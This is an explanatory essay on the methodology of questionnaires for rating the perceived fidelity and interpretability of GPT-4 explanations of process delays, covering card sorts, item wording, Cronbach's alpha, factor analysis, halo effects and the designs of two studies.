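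Petter and colleagues ran further simulations with a larger model, using samples of 250 and 500. Real effects on a wrongly specified outcome became non-significant when the formative items correlated at 0.7, and also at 0.4 in the smaller sample. They then added an effect of 0.03, which should have been too small to be significant, but it came out as significant with 500 cases and correlations of 0.4 to 0.7. Specifying the construct correctly reduces the risk of such errors but doesn't eliminate it. The false positive still occurred with the correct specification, although the estimate was then so small that a careful researcher would have had reason to doubt it.

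None of these figures applies directly to the two studies of explanations, because they compare plain averages. The average of 6, 5 and 4 is 5 whether one calls the construct formative or reflective, so the label cannot inflate a difference between two groups by 429%. The label does affect which items to choose, how to weight them, and which checks make sense. Freeze and Raschke, whom Fahland and colleagues cite on formative constructs, say that internal consistency is not a meaningful test of such constructs.

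The simulations would be relevant if someone reanalysed the ratings with a structural equation model. In that model, fidelity would be an outcome of the knowledge in the prompt, so the main risk would be missing a real effect. The business-process study would also be poorly suited to this reanalysis because its final analysis used 47 responses, far fewer than any of the simulated samples.

### Does formative measurement measure anything?

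Some methodologists think researchers should give up formative models. Edwards once treated them as potentially viable, but by 2011 had joined critics such as Howell, Breivik and Wilcox (2007). *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* reports that most authors now reject formative measurement, with a few exceptions. Bollen and Diamantopoulos are among the exceptions and subtitled their defence "A Minority Report".

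One of Edwards's objections is that a score made of different things is hard to interpret. Survey designers avoid asking for a single rating of whether an employee is skilled, dedicated and helpful, because nobody could tell what a 4 meant. Averaging three separate ratings creates the same problem. This objection is very strong for perceived fidelity. An explanation that scores 2 for completeness, 6 for soundness and 4 for causability has the same average as one that scores 6, 2 and 4. The first is accurate but leaves a lot out, while the second covers most of what it should but gets much of it wrong, which should worry a tax office far more.

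Howell and colleagues, like Edwards, also object that the meaning of a formative construct changes with the outcomes researchers use to estimate its weights. For example, soundness may receive most of the weight in a study that predicts whether taxpayers trust the decision, while completeness may receive more in one that predicts whether they phone with further questions. Both studies would report an effect of "perceived fidelity" but measure different mixtures of its parts. Bollen and Diamantopoulos reply that reflective constructs can have the same problem. That is a fair defence of formative models in general, but it doesn't help researchers compare fidelity scores across studies with different outcomes. Fixing the weights in advance does help, because they then don't depend on the outcome.

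The objection about measurement error is weaker here. A simple formative model assumes that each part is measured without error, but people misread questions and answer carelessly. The two-level model allows for these errors because it estimates completeness from three imperfect items. Edwards recommends a similar structure, with several reflective items for each part and direct items for the overall construct. The plain averages in the two studies don't separate out error, although averaging three items does reduce it.

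The most fundamental disagreement is about causation. Edwards argues that a part cannot cause the whole it belongs to, because a cause and its effect must be distinct, and that questionnaire scores cannot cause anything, because they only record answers. Bollen and Diamantopoulos hold that constructs exist independently of their measures and that theory determines the direction of causation.

For perceived fidelity, the answer depends largely on whether readers have an overall sense of an explanation's faithfulness, apart from their views on its completeness, soundness and causability. If they do, noticing a missing fact could change that sense, so the dimensions can reasonably be called causes. Researchers could then ask readers about their overall sense directly and estimate how much each dimension contributes to it. If "perceived fidelity" is only a name for the three dimensions taken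 together, they define it rather than cause it, and the score is a composite whose weights somebody has chosen. The two studies never asked for an overall judgement, so their fidelity scores are best treated as composites.

### Reporting the dimensions separately

If the overall construct is only a label, Edwards suggests leaving it out and analysing the dimensions instead. For the pizza explanations, one would report that clarity and compactness went down and comprehensibility went up, with the uncertainty of each change. Nobody would need to agree on weights, and a reader who cared mostly about comprehensibility could look directly at that result.

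Petter and colleagues are wary of this approach because it makes models larger and because a pattern in the parts may not hold for the whole. Each dimension is also scored from three items instead of nine, so its score is usually noisier. Testing six dimensions instead of two also raises the risk of false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one is about 26% with six independent tests and about 10% with two. The real figure for six is probably lower, since the dimensions are unlikely to be fully independent, but a study with 47 usable responses still needs to account for this risk.

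For most studies of explanations, it makes sense to publish all six dimension scores, even when the hypotheses concern only fidelity and interpretability. Researchers who also want overall scores can choose the weights before they see any ratings, explain the choice, and report whether other reasonable weights would reverse the direction of an effect. In the pizza case, they would have had to report that the direction of the effect on interpretability depended on the weights.

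## Choosing or writing the questions and testing them on judges

Once researchers have defined fidelity and interpretability, they need statements for people to rate, which they can take from an existing questionnaire or write themselves. Using an existing questionnaire is less work. It also lets researchers compare their results with those of earlier studies, but only if it covers the qualities they care about and all the studies use the same version.

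### How rarely studies share a questionnaire

*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024) reviews 73 papers that tested explanations of AI systems on users. Only 19 (26%) used a questionnaire or other evaluation framework that appeared in at least one other paper in the sample. In the rest, researchers created their own measures or adapted them from a study that appeared only once. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) still calls for validated questionnaires.

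Studies that name the same questionnaire may use different versions of it. Four papers in the 2024 review used the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues published in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). Two used eight items rated from 1 to 5, one used five items rated from 1 to 7, and one gave no details. An average of 5 would be a perfect score in the first two studies but only mildly positive in the third.

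The review may be wrong that none of the four papers used the original scale. It describes that scale as nine items rated for importance on a 3-point scale, but Hoffman and colleagues gave that form to the experts who judged their draft items, not to users. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) describes the version for users as eight items rated from 1 to 5, so two of the four papers may have used the scale as intended. The revised version in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) has seven items. Even specialists can confuse these versions, so researchers who borrow a scale should print every item and response option they used.

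*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) includes its version of the questionnaire, in which one item has changed meaning. The original item asks users whether they understand the explanation of how a tool works, while the new one asks whether the explanation has taught them how it works. Someone could understand an explanation that leaves out most of how the tool works, and would then agree with the original item but not the new one. The 196 participants had to be fluent in German, so the change may have come from translation.

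### What the existing questionnaires measure

Researchers have designed questionnaires for different purposes. Wijekoon and colleagues wanted to evaluate whole interactions, such as a student's conversation with a chatbot that recommends courses. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out which input variables people understand, so that developers could favour those variables when building a model. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) measured how well users feel they can predict what a system will do.

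| Questionnaire | What people rate | Items | Who helped to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale | Whether they feel they understand an AI system | 8, later 7 | 35 judges; 8 volunteers |
| System Causability Scale | Whether explanations help them understand causes | 10 | One small medical pilot |
| XAI Experience Quality (XEQ) scale | A whole interaction with a system that explains itself | 18 | 13 experts; 238 participants |
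| Feature Understandability Scale | One input variable, such as a credit score | 8 for numbers, 9 for categories | 6 experts; 5 people in focus groups; 89 in a pilot; 1,440 participants |
| Perceived System Predictability scale | Whether they feel able to predict a system | 6 | 6 experts; 25 people in interviews; two studies of 200 |

Another questionnaire, by Vilone and Longo (2023), has 12 items for rating explanations that XAI methods produce. One item is about whether the user needed outside help, such as a book or another person, to understand the method. Rossberg and colleagues changed it to "I require no support to understand the feature."

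Researchers can quickly check whether a questionnaire fits a new case by rewriting its items to suit that case. For the taxpayer whose refund was too small, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale's item about detail becomes "This explanation of why my refund was $100 short has sufficient detail", which works well. The items about how to use the tool and how accurate it is have no obvious equivalent. The items that work are mostly about understanding, satisfaction, detail and completeness. None is about whether the explanation is true or gives the reasons for what happened, so a researcher who used only this scale would miss two of the three dimensions of fidelity.

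The other questionnaires don't fit the refund case any better. A taxpayer who has received one letter has little reason to predict what the system will write next, and a scale for single input variables doesn't cover the letter as a whole. The XEQ scale would be a good choice if the tax office let applicants ask follow-up questions, because it includes items about the whole exchange. Fahland and colleagues therefore had good reason to write their own questionnaire, and they based their first draft on existing scales.

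### How much testing is enough

Some of these questionnaires have had very little testing. At a meeting of XAI researchers, 35 people rated each draft item of the Explanation Satisfaction Scale as essential, useful or unnecessary. Hoffman and colleagues converted the share of judges who rated an item essential or useful to a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means half did. The average scores for different groups of judges ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, or about 72% to 80% approval. The recommended minimum was 0.50, but Hoffman and colleagues considered the lower scores reasonable for a panel of this size.

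Hoffman and colleagues then asked eight volunteers to rate good explanations and deliberately bad ones. The good ones had a higher average total (42.75 against 30.00), but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The bad explanations were sparse, contained irrelevant details and were partly false, so the trial couldn't show which of these faults had lowered the ratings. Eight items rated from 1 to 5 can total at most 40, so the volunteers must have used yet another version of the scale. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but a trial with eight people is weak evidence for that.

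A large sample doesn't guarantee good items either. While refining their scale, Rossberg and colleagues rejected a focus-group participant's suggestion that people rate whether a variable was fair, because they decided that fairness was not part of understanding. Yet the final scale contains the item "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome." A mortgage applicant could understand exactly how a postcode affects the decision and still think it unfair to use it. In the ratings from 1,440 participants, this item correlates closely with two others about whether the variable is important and should be used, but that doesn't make it a measure of understanding.

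Wijekoon and colleagues asked experts whether each item was relevant and clear, but they sorted the items into four dimensions themselves. For example, they put "The experience helped me build trust in the AI system" under learning. Other people might have put it elsewhere, and a card sort is an easy way to find out.

### How the card sort worked

In a card sort, judges put each item into the category that fits it best. If they keep putting an item about completeness under clarity, people are probably not reading it as the researchers intended.

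Fahland and colleagues wrote five items for each of eight categories: the six dimensions of explanation quality, plus curiosity and trust. Five judges sorted the 40 items into these categories with KardSort, an online tool. The researchers generally reworded items that fewer than half the judges had put in the intended category. They reworded 15 items before giving the new set to five different judges, and another seven before a final panel of five. They then kept the three items that best fitted each category, for a total of 24.

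One of the two numbers the researchers tracked was the *hit ratio*, the share of placements that matched their intention. In the first round, for example, five judges each placed five comprehensibility items, making 25 placements. Eight of these were in the comprehensibility category, so the hit ratio was 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32. A judge who placed items at random among eight categories would get about 0.13.

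*Inter-rater agreement* is how often the judges agree with each other, whether or not they agree with the researchers. If all the judges put a comprehensibility item under clarity, they agree perfectly but the hit ratio is zero. The item is clear enough, but it measures something other than comprehensibility. When both agreement and the hit ratio are low, the item is ambiguous or the categories overlap.

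These are the results:

| Dimension | Hit ratio, first five judges | Hit ratio, final three items | Agreement, final three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Soundness | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Causability | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Clarity | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Compactness | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Comprehensibility | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Curiosity | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
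| Trust | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Rewording seems to have helped the causability items a great deal, since their hit ratio had already risen to 0.64 before the researchers dropped the two weakest. The hit ratio for the five completeness items, however, fell from 0.72 to 0.61 over the three rounds, and it reached 0.76 only because the researchers then kept the best three.

The final figures are probably a little too high for every dimension. The researchers used the same judges' placements to choose the items and to score them, so some items will have been chosen partly by luck. A new panel sorting only the 24 chosen items would give a fairer estimate.

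Judges put one soundness item under soundness 60% of the time and under trust 33% of the time, so some of them read a statement about whether the explanation was truthful as a statement about whether they trusted the tool. The researchers later adjust the fidelity ratings for trust, so if this item partly measures trust, the adjustment may remove some of the perceived fidelity they want to study.

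### The item that judges put under clarity

Comprehensibility had by far the lowest final hit ratio, at 0.47. Judges placed its three items correctly 50%, 30% and 60% of the time, which averages to that ratio. They put the weakest item under clarity 40% of the time and under compactness 30%.

These percentages probably cover only the ten judges who saw the item in its final wording, because 30% of all 15 judges would be 4.5 people. In that case, four judges chose clarity, three chose comprehensibility and three chose compactness. Ten judges make 45 pairs. Six pairs agreed on clarity, three on comprehensibility and three on compactness, so the agreement was 12 ÷ 45, or about 0.27. The same calculation for the other two items gives 0.24 and 0.38, and the average of all three is the published 0.30.

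The sort shows that the judges couldn't tell which of the three dimensions of interpretability the item was about. It doesn't show that the item belongs under clarity, because with only ten judges, the gap between 40% and 30% is one person.

Fahland and colleagues kept the item because its wording matched their definition of comprehensibility perfectly. They say a later analysis of the survey answers supported this decision, but it shows only that the item goes reasonably well with the other two comprehensibility items. It doesn't test whether the item would go just as well with the clarity items.

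Matching the definition is a weak reason to keep the item. If an item follows its definition exactly and most judges still assign it to another category, the definition is probably at fault. The definition of comprehensibility combines whether the explanation fits the reader's understanding of the problem with whether the reader knows how to react, and judges may have seen either as a result of clear writing. The researchers could have narrowed the definition to how easily a reader can follow the explanation, written new items and run a fourth round. If judges still couldn't separate comprehensibility from clarity, merging the two would have made sense.

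Keeping the item makes differences between the dimensions harder to interpret. If a model's explanations score higher for clarity, this item may also raise their comprehensibility score. It affects the interpretability average less, because all three categories that judges chose for the item belong to interpretability.

### What a card sort cannot show

Judges can sort only the cards they receive, so even a perfect sort of all 24 items won't reveal a missing dimension. For example, none of the six dimensions is specifically about whether an explanation admits uncertainty. Readers might care a lot about this, because a language model may present a guess about the cause of a delay as an established fact.

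To find missing dimensions, researchers have to ask open questions, preferably before they write the items. Schuff and colleagues first asked 20 people what understanding an AI system meant to them, and most brought up predictability unprompted. The researchers then asked another 20 people what it was like to feel able to predict such a system. Some answers were about having seen enough of its behaviour, and others about whether it behaved consistently. Both ideas became parts of the scale.

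One of Rossberg and colleagues' focus groups raised the idea that understanding a variable includes knowing how a change in it would affect the outcome. Someone might know that debt affects a mortgage decision without knowing that more debt makes rejection more likely. The researchers added this idea to their draft. Wijekoon and colleagues collected 33 items from existing questionnaires and found that most were about single explanations, so they wrote seven new ones about the interaction.

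Nearly identical items can also have a high hit ratio. Judges would easily sort "The explanation is short", "The explanation is brief" and "The explanation is not long" under compactness. But a researcher would learn little more from all three than from one, and would not learn whether the explanation was simple as well as short.

### Two questions in one

Judges can also put a badly written item in the right category. One of the business-process study's trust items reads, "I find the LLM tool to be highly reliable and accurate consistently." This item is obviously about trust, and judges put each of the three trust items in the right category at least 87% of the time. But it is *double-barrelled*, meaning it contains two or more claims that a person might rate differently. A participant who thinks the tool usually works but often gets details wrong has no good way to answer.

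Researchers can spot such items by looking for words like "and" and "or", splitting the statement there, and trying to imagine someone who agrees with only one half. If such a person is easy to imagine, the item should become two items or lose one half. Limonad and colleagues made this kind of fix, perhaps unintentionally, when they dropped "outcomes" from the completeness item about "all aspects and outcomes". An explanation of a late fine might cover every aspect of the delay without mentioning its outcomes, such as a missed deadline for appeal.

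Some double-barrelled items don't contain "and". One item used in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) has a sentence describing the tool as very reliable, followed by one stating that the user can count on it to be correct all the time. Most people would call a car reliable even if it had broken down once, so they might well agree with the first sentence and not the second. The item "The [tool] is efficient in that it works very quickly" has a similar problem, because a tool can be quick but waste the user's time with useless answers.

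An "and" in a questionnaire item is harmless if nobody would rate the two halves differently. "The explanation is short and brief" is clumsy, but it measures only one quality.

### Questions that participants cannot answer

Other items are clear but ask for knowledge that participants don't have. For each item, researchers should work out what a person needs to see to answer it and check whether the survey shows them that information.

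The reworded completeness item in the tax-refund study fails this test for an ordinary taxpayer. It states that the explanation covers all aspects related to the status of "your application". Only someone with the reference explanation could judge that, and the item doesn't mention the reference. "Your" is also awkward because participants were reading about somebody else's application.

The word "consistently" in the trust item is also a problem. Participants read three explanations in the business-process study, and in the tax-refund study they read two, each from a different model. That is far too few to judge whether any model is consistently accurate, so their answers probably reflect what they already thought of language models. This may be acceptable for a background factor, but then the item should be about language models in general.

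These are possible replacements:

| Original item | Problem | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation covers all aspects related to the status of your application | Readers can't know all the aspects | The explanation includes every reason given in the reference explanation |
| The tool is highly reliable and accurate consistently | Several claims, and too little experience to judge them | In general, I trust what language models tell me |
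| I received the explanations in a timely and efficient manner (XEQ scale) | Two claims | I received the explanations when I needed them |

The first replacement works only when participants can see a reference explanation. Without one, a researcher could ask participants whether the explanation answered all their questions. They can answer that, but it measures something narrower than completeness.

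### Trying the items on readers

The judges in a card sort say what each item seems to be about, but they don't answer it. To find out how people answer, Schuff and colleagues showed 20 people the predictions of an imaginary system and asked them to rate the system on 40 draft items. The participants also put each item into their own words and explained how they chose their rating. As a result, the researchers removed 15 items and combined or rewrote others.

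Fahland and colleagues also found that some participants described their opinion as neutral but chose 5 on the scale from 1 to 7, where the middle is 4. They then gave each of the seven points its own label, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Researchers who reuse the questionnaire should check whether people treat 4 as the middle.

Negative items also need to be tested. Hoffman and colleagues dropped the only one in their draft Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which was about irrelevant details, because many of the judges found it confusing. But when every item is positive, a participant who agrees with everything without reading gets a perfect score. To address this, Rossberg and colleagues added an item with the instruction to select "Neutral" and discarded the ratings of anyone who didn't.

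The people who try out the items should resemble the people who will answer them. When Rossberg and colleagues showed their draft to 89 members of the public, people complained most often about long items and difficult words. Drivers waiting to hear about a parking fine might well have made the same complaints about Fahland and colleagues' completeness item, which uses "encompasses" and "the condition".

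## Checking the finished scale statistically

After participants answer the questions, researchers can check whether answers about the same dimension correlate, and whether they correlate more strongly with each other than with answers about other dimensions.

### Cronbach's alpha

The usual measure of how well items go together is Cronbach's alpha:

alpha = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

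Here k is the number of items, and the total score is the sum of a person's ratings. Suppose four people rate three items about completeness:

| Person | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| **Variance** | 3.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 19.33 |

The item variances add up to 7.33, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 7.33 ÷ 19.33), or 0.93. Alpha is high because people who rated one item highly also rated the others highly, which spreads out the totals. If the items were unrelated, the variance of the total would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be 0.

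Alpha also rises with the number of items. If the average correlation between items is 0.32, three items have an alpha of about 0.59 and nine have an alpha of about 0.81.

Fahland and colleagues report these alphas for the business-process study. The average correlations are estimated from the alphas, assuming that the items in a dimension have similar variances.

| Dimension | Alpha | Average correlation between its items |
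|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Clarity | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Causability | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Comprehensibility | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Soundness | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Compactness | 0.49 | 0.24 |

For the constructs as wholes, alpha was 0.81 for fidelity and 0.80 for interpretability.

Fahland and colleagues treat values from 0.6 to 0.8 as acceptable, and only compactness falls below that range. *Construct Measurement and Validation Procedures in MIS and Behavioral Research* (MacKenzie, Podsakoff and Podsakoff, 2011) gives 0.70 as the accepted standard for new scales. Only completeness and clarity meet that standard, though causability comes very close.

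A low alpha means that individual scores are imprecise. The typical error in a person's score is roughly the standard deviation times √(1 − alpha). In one of the pizza-delivery groups, this error is about 0.5 points for completeness and 0.8 for compactness, on a scale whose ends are only six points apart.

Judges sorted the compactness items more accurately than those of any other dimension of explanation quality, but participants didn't answer them consistently. One possible reason is that the definition covers both simplicity and brevity, and a short explanation can be hard to follow. Removing the weakest item raised alpha only to 0.516. Fahland and colleagues repeated their main analyses without that item, found no significant change, and kept the item.

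### Factor analysis, one dimension at a time

Factor analysis looks for a small number of underlying variables that could explain the correlations among many items. An item's loading is how strongly it relates to one of those variables. Fahland and colleagues analyzed the three items of each dimension separately. Each analysis produced a single component, and every loading was above their threshold of 0.4.

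This test is very easy to pass. The published figures are consistent with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the items that captures as much of their variance as possible. With three items, the first component always captures at least a third of the variance, even if the items are unrelated. A third of the variance corresponds to a typical loading of 0.58, which is well above 0.4. The weakest compactness item had a loading of 0.584, and the compactness component captured 50% of the variance, compared with 84% for completeness.

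If the items have the same numbers in the card sort and the factor analysis, the soundness item with the weakest loading (0.606) is the one that a third of the judges put under trust. Both methods would then give evidence that this question is faulty.

Analysing the dimensions separately can't show that they are distinct. If all 18 items about explanation quality really measured how much people liked the explanation, any three of them would correlate. Each analysis would then find a single component with high loadings, and the results would look like evidence for six good dimensions. An analysis that leaves out the clarity items can't show that a comprehensibility item belongs with them. For the same reason, the separate analyses can't show that fidelity and interpretability are different constructs.

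To test this, researchers have to analyse all the items together, as Rossberg and colleagues did for their scale about input variables. They first ran an exploratory analysis, which groups items whose answers correlate, and found two factors in the version for numerical variables. One covered what the variable means and how it is measured, and the other its relation to the outcome. They then used a confirmatory analysis, which tests a structure specified in advance, to check whether the two factors fitted the data well enough.

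### One impression or several?

Scales can have good alphas and still fail to separate the qualities they are meant to measure. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people compared two ways of explaining why an online review was real or fake: text written by ChatGPT, and the review itself with important words highlighted. They did this for six reviews and answered questions about six qualities, including understandability, satisfaction and trust.

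The alphas ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, so every quality met the usual threshold. But in a confirmatory factor analysis, the estimated correlation was 0.99 between satisfaction and understandability and 0.96 between trust and decision support. Satisfaction shared about 75% of its variance with its own items and 98% with understandability. The questionnaire therefore gives almost no basis for saying that an explanation was more satisfying than understandable.

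The study attributes this to a *halo effect*, in which a general impression influences ratings of specific qualities. A taxpayer who likes the friendly tone of a letter may rate it as more complete, truthful and compact than it is. The question format may have strengthened the effect, because participants had to say which explanation was better on each quality, and someone with a favourite could keep choosing it. Only mental effort was less closely correlated with the other qualities, at 0.21 to 0.35. Its items were also the only ones where choosing an explanation counted against that explanation, so the wording may account for some of the difference.

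Two other studies differ on how many separate impressions people form of an explanation. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) used explanations that describe what would have to change for a system to give a different result. A single component accounted for 74.1% of the variance in five ratings, so the researchers averaged them into one quality score. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found three factors among seven ratings. Trust, feasibility and consistency loaded strongly on one factor, while understandability loaded mainly on another. The second study gives some support to treating interpretability as a separate construct, but neither study used the 18 items from the business-process study.

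The published alphas suggest that those 18 items may have a similar problem. If the alpha of 0.80 for interpretability comes from all nine items, their average correlation is about 0.31. The average between items from different dimensions is about 0.28. The compactness items correlate with each other at about 0.24, so they seem to correlate at least as strongly with the clarity and comprehensibility items. These are rough estimates, but researchers with the raw ratings could check them in minutes.

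A proper test compares confirmatory models of all 18 items. One has a single factor, a general impression that affects every answer, and another has six correlated factors, one for each dimension. The six-factor model always fits at least as well because it is more flexible, so researchers test whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. They compare the models' chi-square values, which measure how badly each fits. Here the six-factor model estimates 15 more parameters, so the difference has to exceed about 25 to be significant at the 5% level. A drop in chi-square from 240 to 150 would therefore justify separating the dimensions, whereas with a drop from 165 to 150, one general impression would explain the answers about as well.

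Even if the six-factor model fits best, a strong halo may remain. To check, researchers can add a general factor that affects all 18 items alongside the six dimensions, then see whether the fit improves and how large the general factor's loadings are. If a compactness item has a loading of 0.7 on the general factor and 0.2 on compactness, the general factor accounts for 49% of the item's variance and compactness for 4%. An average of such items is a poor measure of compactness, even if its alpha is high.

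The general factor may be a halo, or some explanations may really be better in every way. To rule out the second possibility, researchers can subtract each explanation's average rating from the individual ratings, which leaves only differences between people who read the same text. If the general factor remains, it comes from the readers. It could be a halo, a habit of choosing high numbers, or an attitude people already had, such as trust in the model, which goes with higher ratings.

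An experiment would give stronger evidence. MacKenzie and colleagues recommend varying the quality a scale is supposed to measure and checking whether the scores change with it, one dimension at a time if the construct has several. The tax office's letter could give one group the true reason for the missing $100 and another group a false reason of the same length. The second group's soundness scores should be lower, but its compactness scores should be the same. If its compactness scores were also a point lower, people would be marking the letter down for length because they disliked its content.

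To test whether fidelity and interpretability are distinct, MacKenzie and colleagues suggest checking that their estimated correlation is below 1, or, more strictly, below 0.71, where they would share half their variance. This correlation has to be corrected for measurement error, because random error weakens it and can make unreliable scales look distinct when they aren't. For example, with alphas of 0.63 and 0.69, the scores for soundness and causability would correlate at only about 0.66 even if the two dimensions were identical.

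### The wrong evidence for a formative construct

Fahland and colleagues offer the alphas of 0.81 and 0.80 as evidence that their constructs are internally consistent. But they call the constructs formative, and Freeze and Raschke, whom they cite for that label, reject this test for formative constructs. Formative parts need not correlate, so the high alphas don't support the constructs, just as an alpha of 0.20 would not have counted against them. Petter and colleagues go further and consider very high internal consistency undesirable among formative parts, because it suggests that several of them measure the same thing.

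The overall alphas aren't good evidence for a single underlying quality either. Nine items in three unrelated groups, with correlations of 0.9 within each group, would have an alpha of 0.72. That passes the usual standard, even though averaging the items would combine three separate qualities into one score.

Alpha suits the individual dimensions. For a construct with formative dimensions, MacKenzie and colleagues recommend checking internal consistency within each dimension and using other methods for the construct as a whole.

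### Checks that suit a formative construct

Most of those methods need overall ratings, which the business-process study didn't collect. MacKenzie and colleagues recommend two overall items, but this example uses one to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose that 200 people rate the three dimensions of fidelity and how faithful the explanation seems overall, and that each pair of dimensions correlates at 0.5.

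Researchers should first check for collinearity, which means that the parts overlap so much that nobody can separate their contributions. The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures this:

VIF = 1 ÷ (1 − R²)

R² is the share of one dimension's variance that the other dimensions can predict. In this example, it is 0.33 for each dimension, so the VIF is 1.5, which is harmless. An R² of 0.90 would give a VIF of 10, a traditional limit. Petter and colleagues prefer a limit of 3.3 for formative parts, or an R² of about 0.70. In the fake-review study, the correlation of 0.99 between satisfaction and understandability would alone give a VIF of about 50.

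The next step is to estimate how much each dimension contributes to the overall rating. A regression might give these results:

| Dimension | Weight | Weight ÷ standard error | Variance in the overall rating that only this dimension explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.35 | 5.8 | 8% |
| Soundness | 0.45 | 7.5 | 14% |
| Causability | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.2% |

Causability's weight is less than about twice its standard error, so it is not significant at the 5% level. With a VIF of 1.5, collinearity is unlikely to be the reason. People apparently don't consider causability separately when they judge faithfulness.

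Causability's small influence on the overall rating isn't enough reason to delete it. MacKenzie and colleagues would consider dropping a dimension only if its weight was not significant, its VIF was above 10, and the remaining dimensions still covered everything essential to the construct. A researcher whose definition of fidelity includes giving the reasons should keep causability and report its small influence.

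The same regression shows how well the dimensions as a group match the overall rating, a check often called *redundancy analysis*. The weighted combination correlates with the overall rating at 0.72, so it explains about 53% of the variance. This barely meets the threshold suggested by MacKenzie and colleagues, who say the parts should account for at least half of a construct's variance because otherwise most of its meaning comes from something the researchers haven't identified. A plain average of the three dimensions would correlate at 0.69, so using equal weights, as both studies did, would lose very little.

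The result is meaningful only if respondents understand the overall question as intended. If they take "faithful" to mean "convincing", the analysis will show that the dimensions predict how convincing an explanation is. A halo effect can also inflate the agreement between the dimension ratings and the overall rating, since people who like an explanation will rate it highly on both.

Researchers should also check whether the construct predicts the outcomes it should. A taxpayer who finds an explanation faithful, for example, should be less likely to phone the office for another one. A correlation of −0.40 between perceived fidelity and phoning would support the scale and mean that fidelity explains 16% of the variance in phoning. But if adding soundness as a separate predictor raised that figure to 25%, the combined score would be losing important information about soundness. Recording whether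 people phone is better than asking whether they would, because mood alone may make answers on the same questionnaire agree.

### Why 47 responses are too few

The main analysis in the business-process study used responses from 47 people. MacKenzie and colleagues report that recommended minimum sample sizes for exploratory factor analysis range from 100 to 500 people, or from 3 to 10 people per item. With 18 items, the study had about 2.6 people per item, so its sample was below both ranges.

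These rules are crude because the number of people needed depends on the quality of the items. In simulations cited by MacKenzie and colleagues, 60 to 100 people can be enough if the factors account for most of the variance in the items and each factor has several strong items. If the items are weak, researchers may need 300 to 500. Four of the six dimensions have average correlations below 0.45 and only three items each, so this scale probably needs a sample closer to the larger range. The six-factor model would also have 51 parameters to estimate, which is more than the number of people in the sample.

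Small samples make simpler checks unreliable too. If each of 47 people rates one explanation, an alpha of 0.49 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.7, so the reliability of the compactness score could be very poor or nearly acceptable. A correlation of 0.60 between two scores has an interval of about 0.38 to 0.76, which includes the stricter limit of 0.71. With 250 people, the interval would narrow to about 0.51 to 0.67. In the regression example, a weight of 0.20 would be clearly significant with 200 people but not with 47.

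The 141 sets of ratings came from 47 participants, who each rated three explanations, so the sets are not independent. Someone who rates the pizza explanation generously will probably do the same for the parking fines explanation, and the analysis has to allow for this.

Limonad and colleagues describe the scale as validated but report no alphas or factor analysis for their own version. Their published data contain 256 sets of ratings from 128 people. With about seven people per item, the sample is small for the full six-factor model, but it is large enough for a first look at whether the 18 items form six groups, two or one.

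## Designing the experiment

Even a sound questionnaire can give misleading results if the experiment is poorly designed. The two studies used nearly the same 24 statements, but they differed in what they compared, whom they recruited and how many explanations each person rated.

### What the business-process study compared

Fahland and colleagues received 50 responses from the students, IBM employees and Reddit users they invited, and 49 respondents consented to take part. Of these, 28 were men, 19 were women and two didn't say; 23 were over 45. The final analysis used 47 responses. The researchers had flagged two people whose answers varied unusually little, and they report that leaving out outliers didn't change which results were significant.

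Each participant was randomly assigned to one of two groups. Everyone worked through three cases: late pizza deliveries, slow parking fines and slow loan offers. For each case, they read the reference explanation and then GPT-4's, and rated all 24 statements, giving 72 ratings per person.

The groups read different explanations because the prompts contained different facts:

| Case | Facts in the leaner prompt | Facts added to the richer prompt | Who read the richer version |
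|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza delivery | Feature importance | Order of activities | Group 1 (24 people) |
| Parking fines | Order of activities, feature importance | Causal links | Group 2 (23 people) |
| Loan approval | Order of activities | Causal links | Group 1 (24 people) |

The questionnaire is in effect three small experiments. If causal links had a larger effect on the parking-fines explanation than the order of activities had on the pizza explanation, the reason could be the type of knowledge or the case. The researchers would have needed to test both additions in every case to tell which. Their main hypotheses also compare informed models with "uninformed" ones, but every prompt contained some facts about the process. A prompt with only the question would have allowed that comparison.

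The paper is inconsistent about which group read the explanation based on causal links in the parking-fines case. The table of conditions lists group 2, but the description of the procedure lists group 1. Fahland and colleagues conclude that added knowledge raised perceived fidelity and lowered perceived interpretability, which fits the ratings only if the table is right. If the description is right, causal links had the opposite effects in this case.

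### What the tax-refund study compared

Limonad and colleagues recruited 128 people by email, first through partners in an EU research project and then through their networks. About 59% were men, 77% had a graduate education, and 93% rated their digital literacy at least 5 out of 7.

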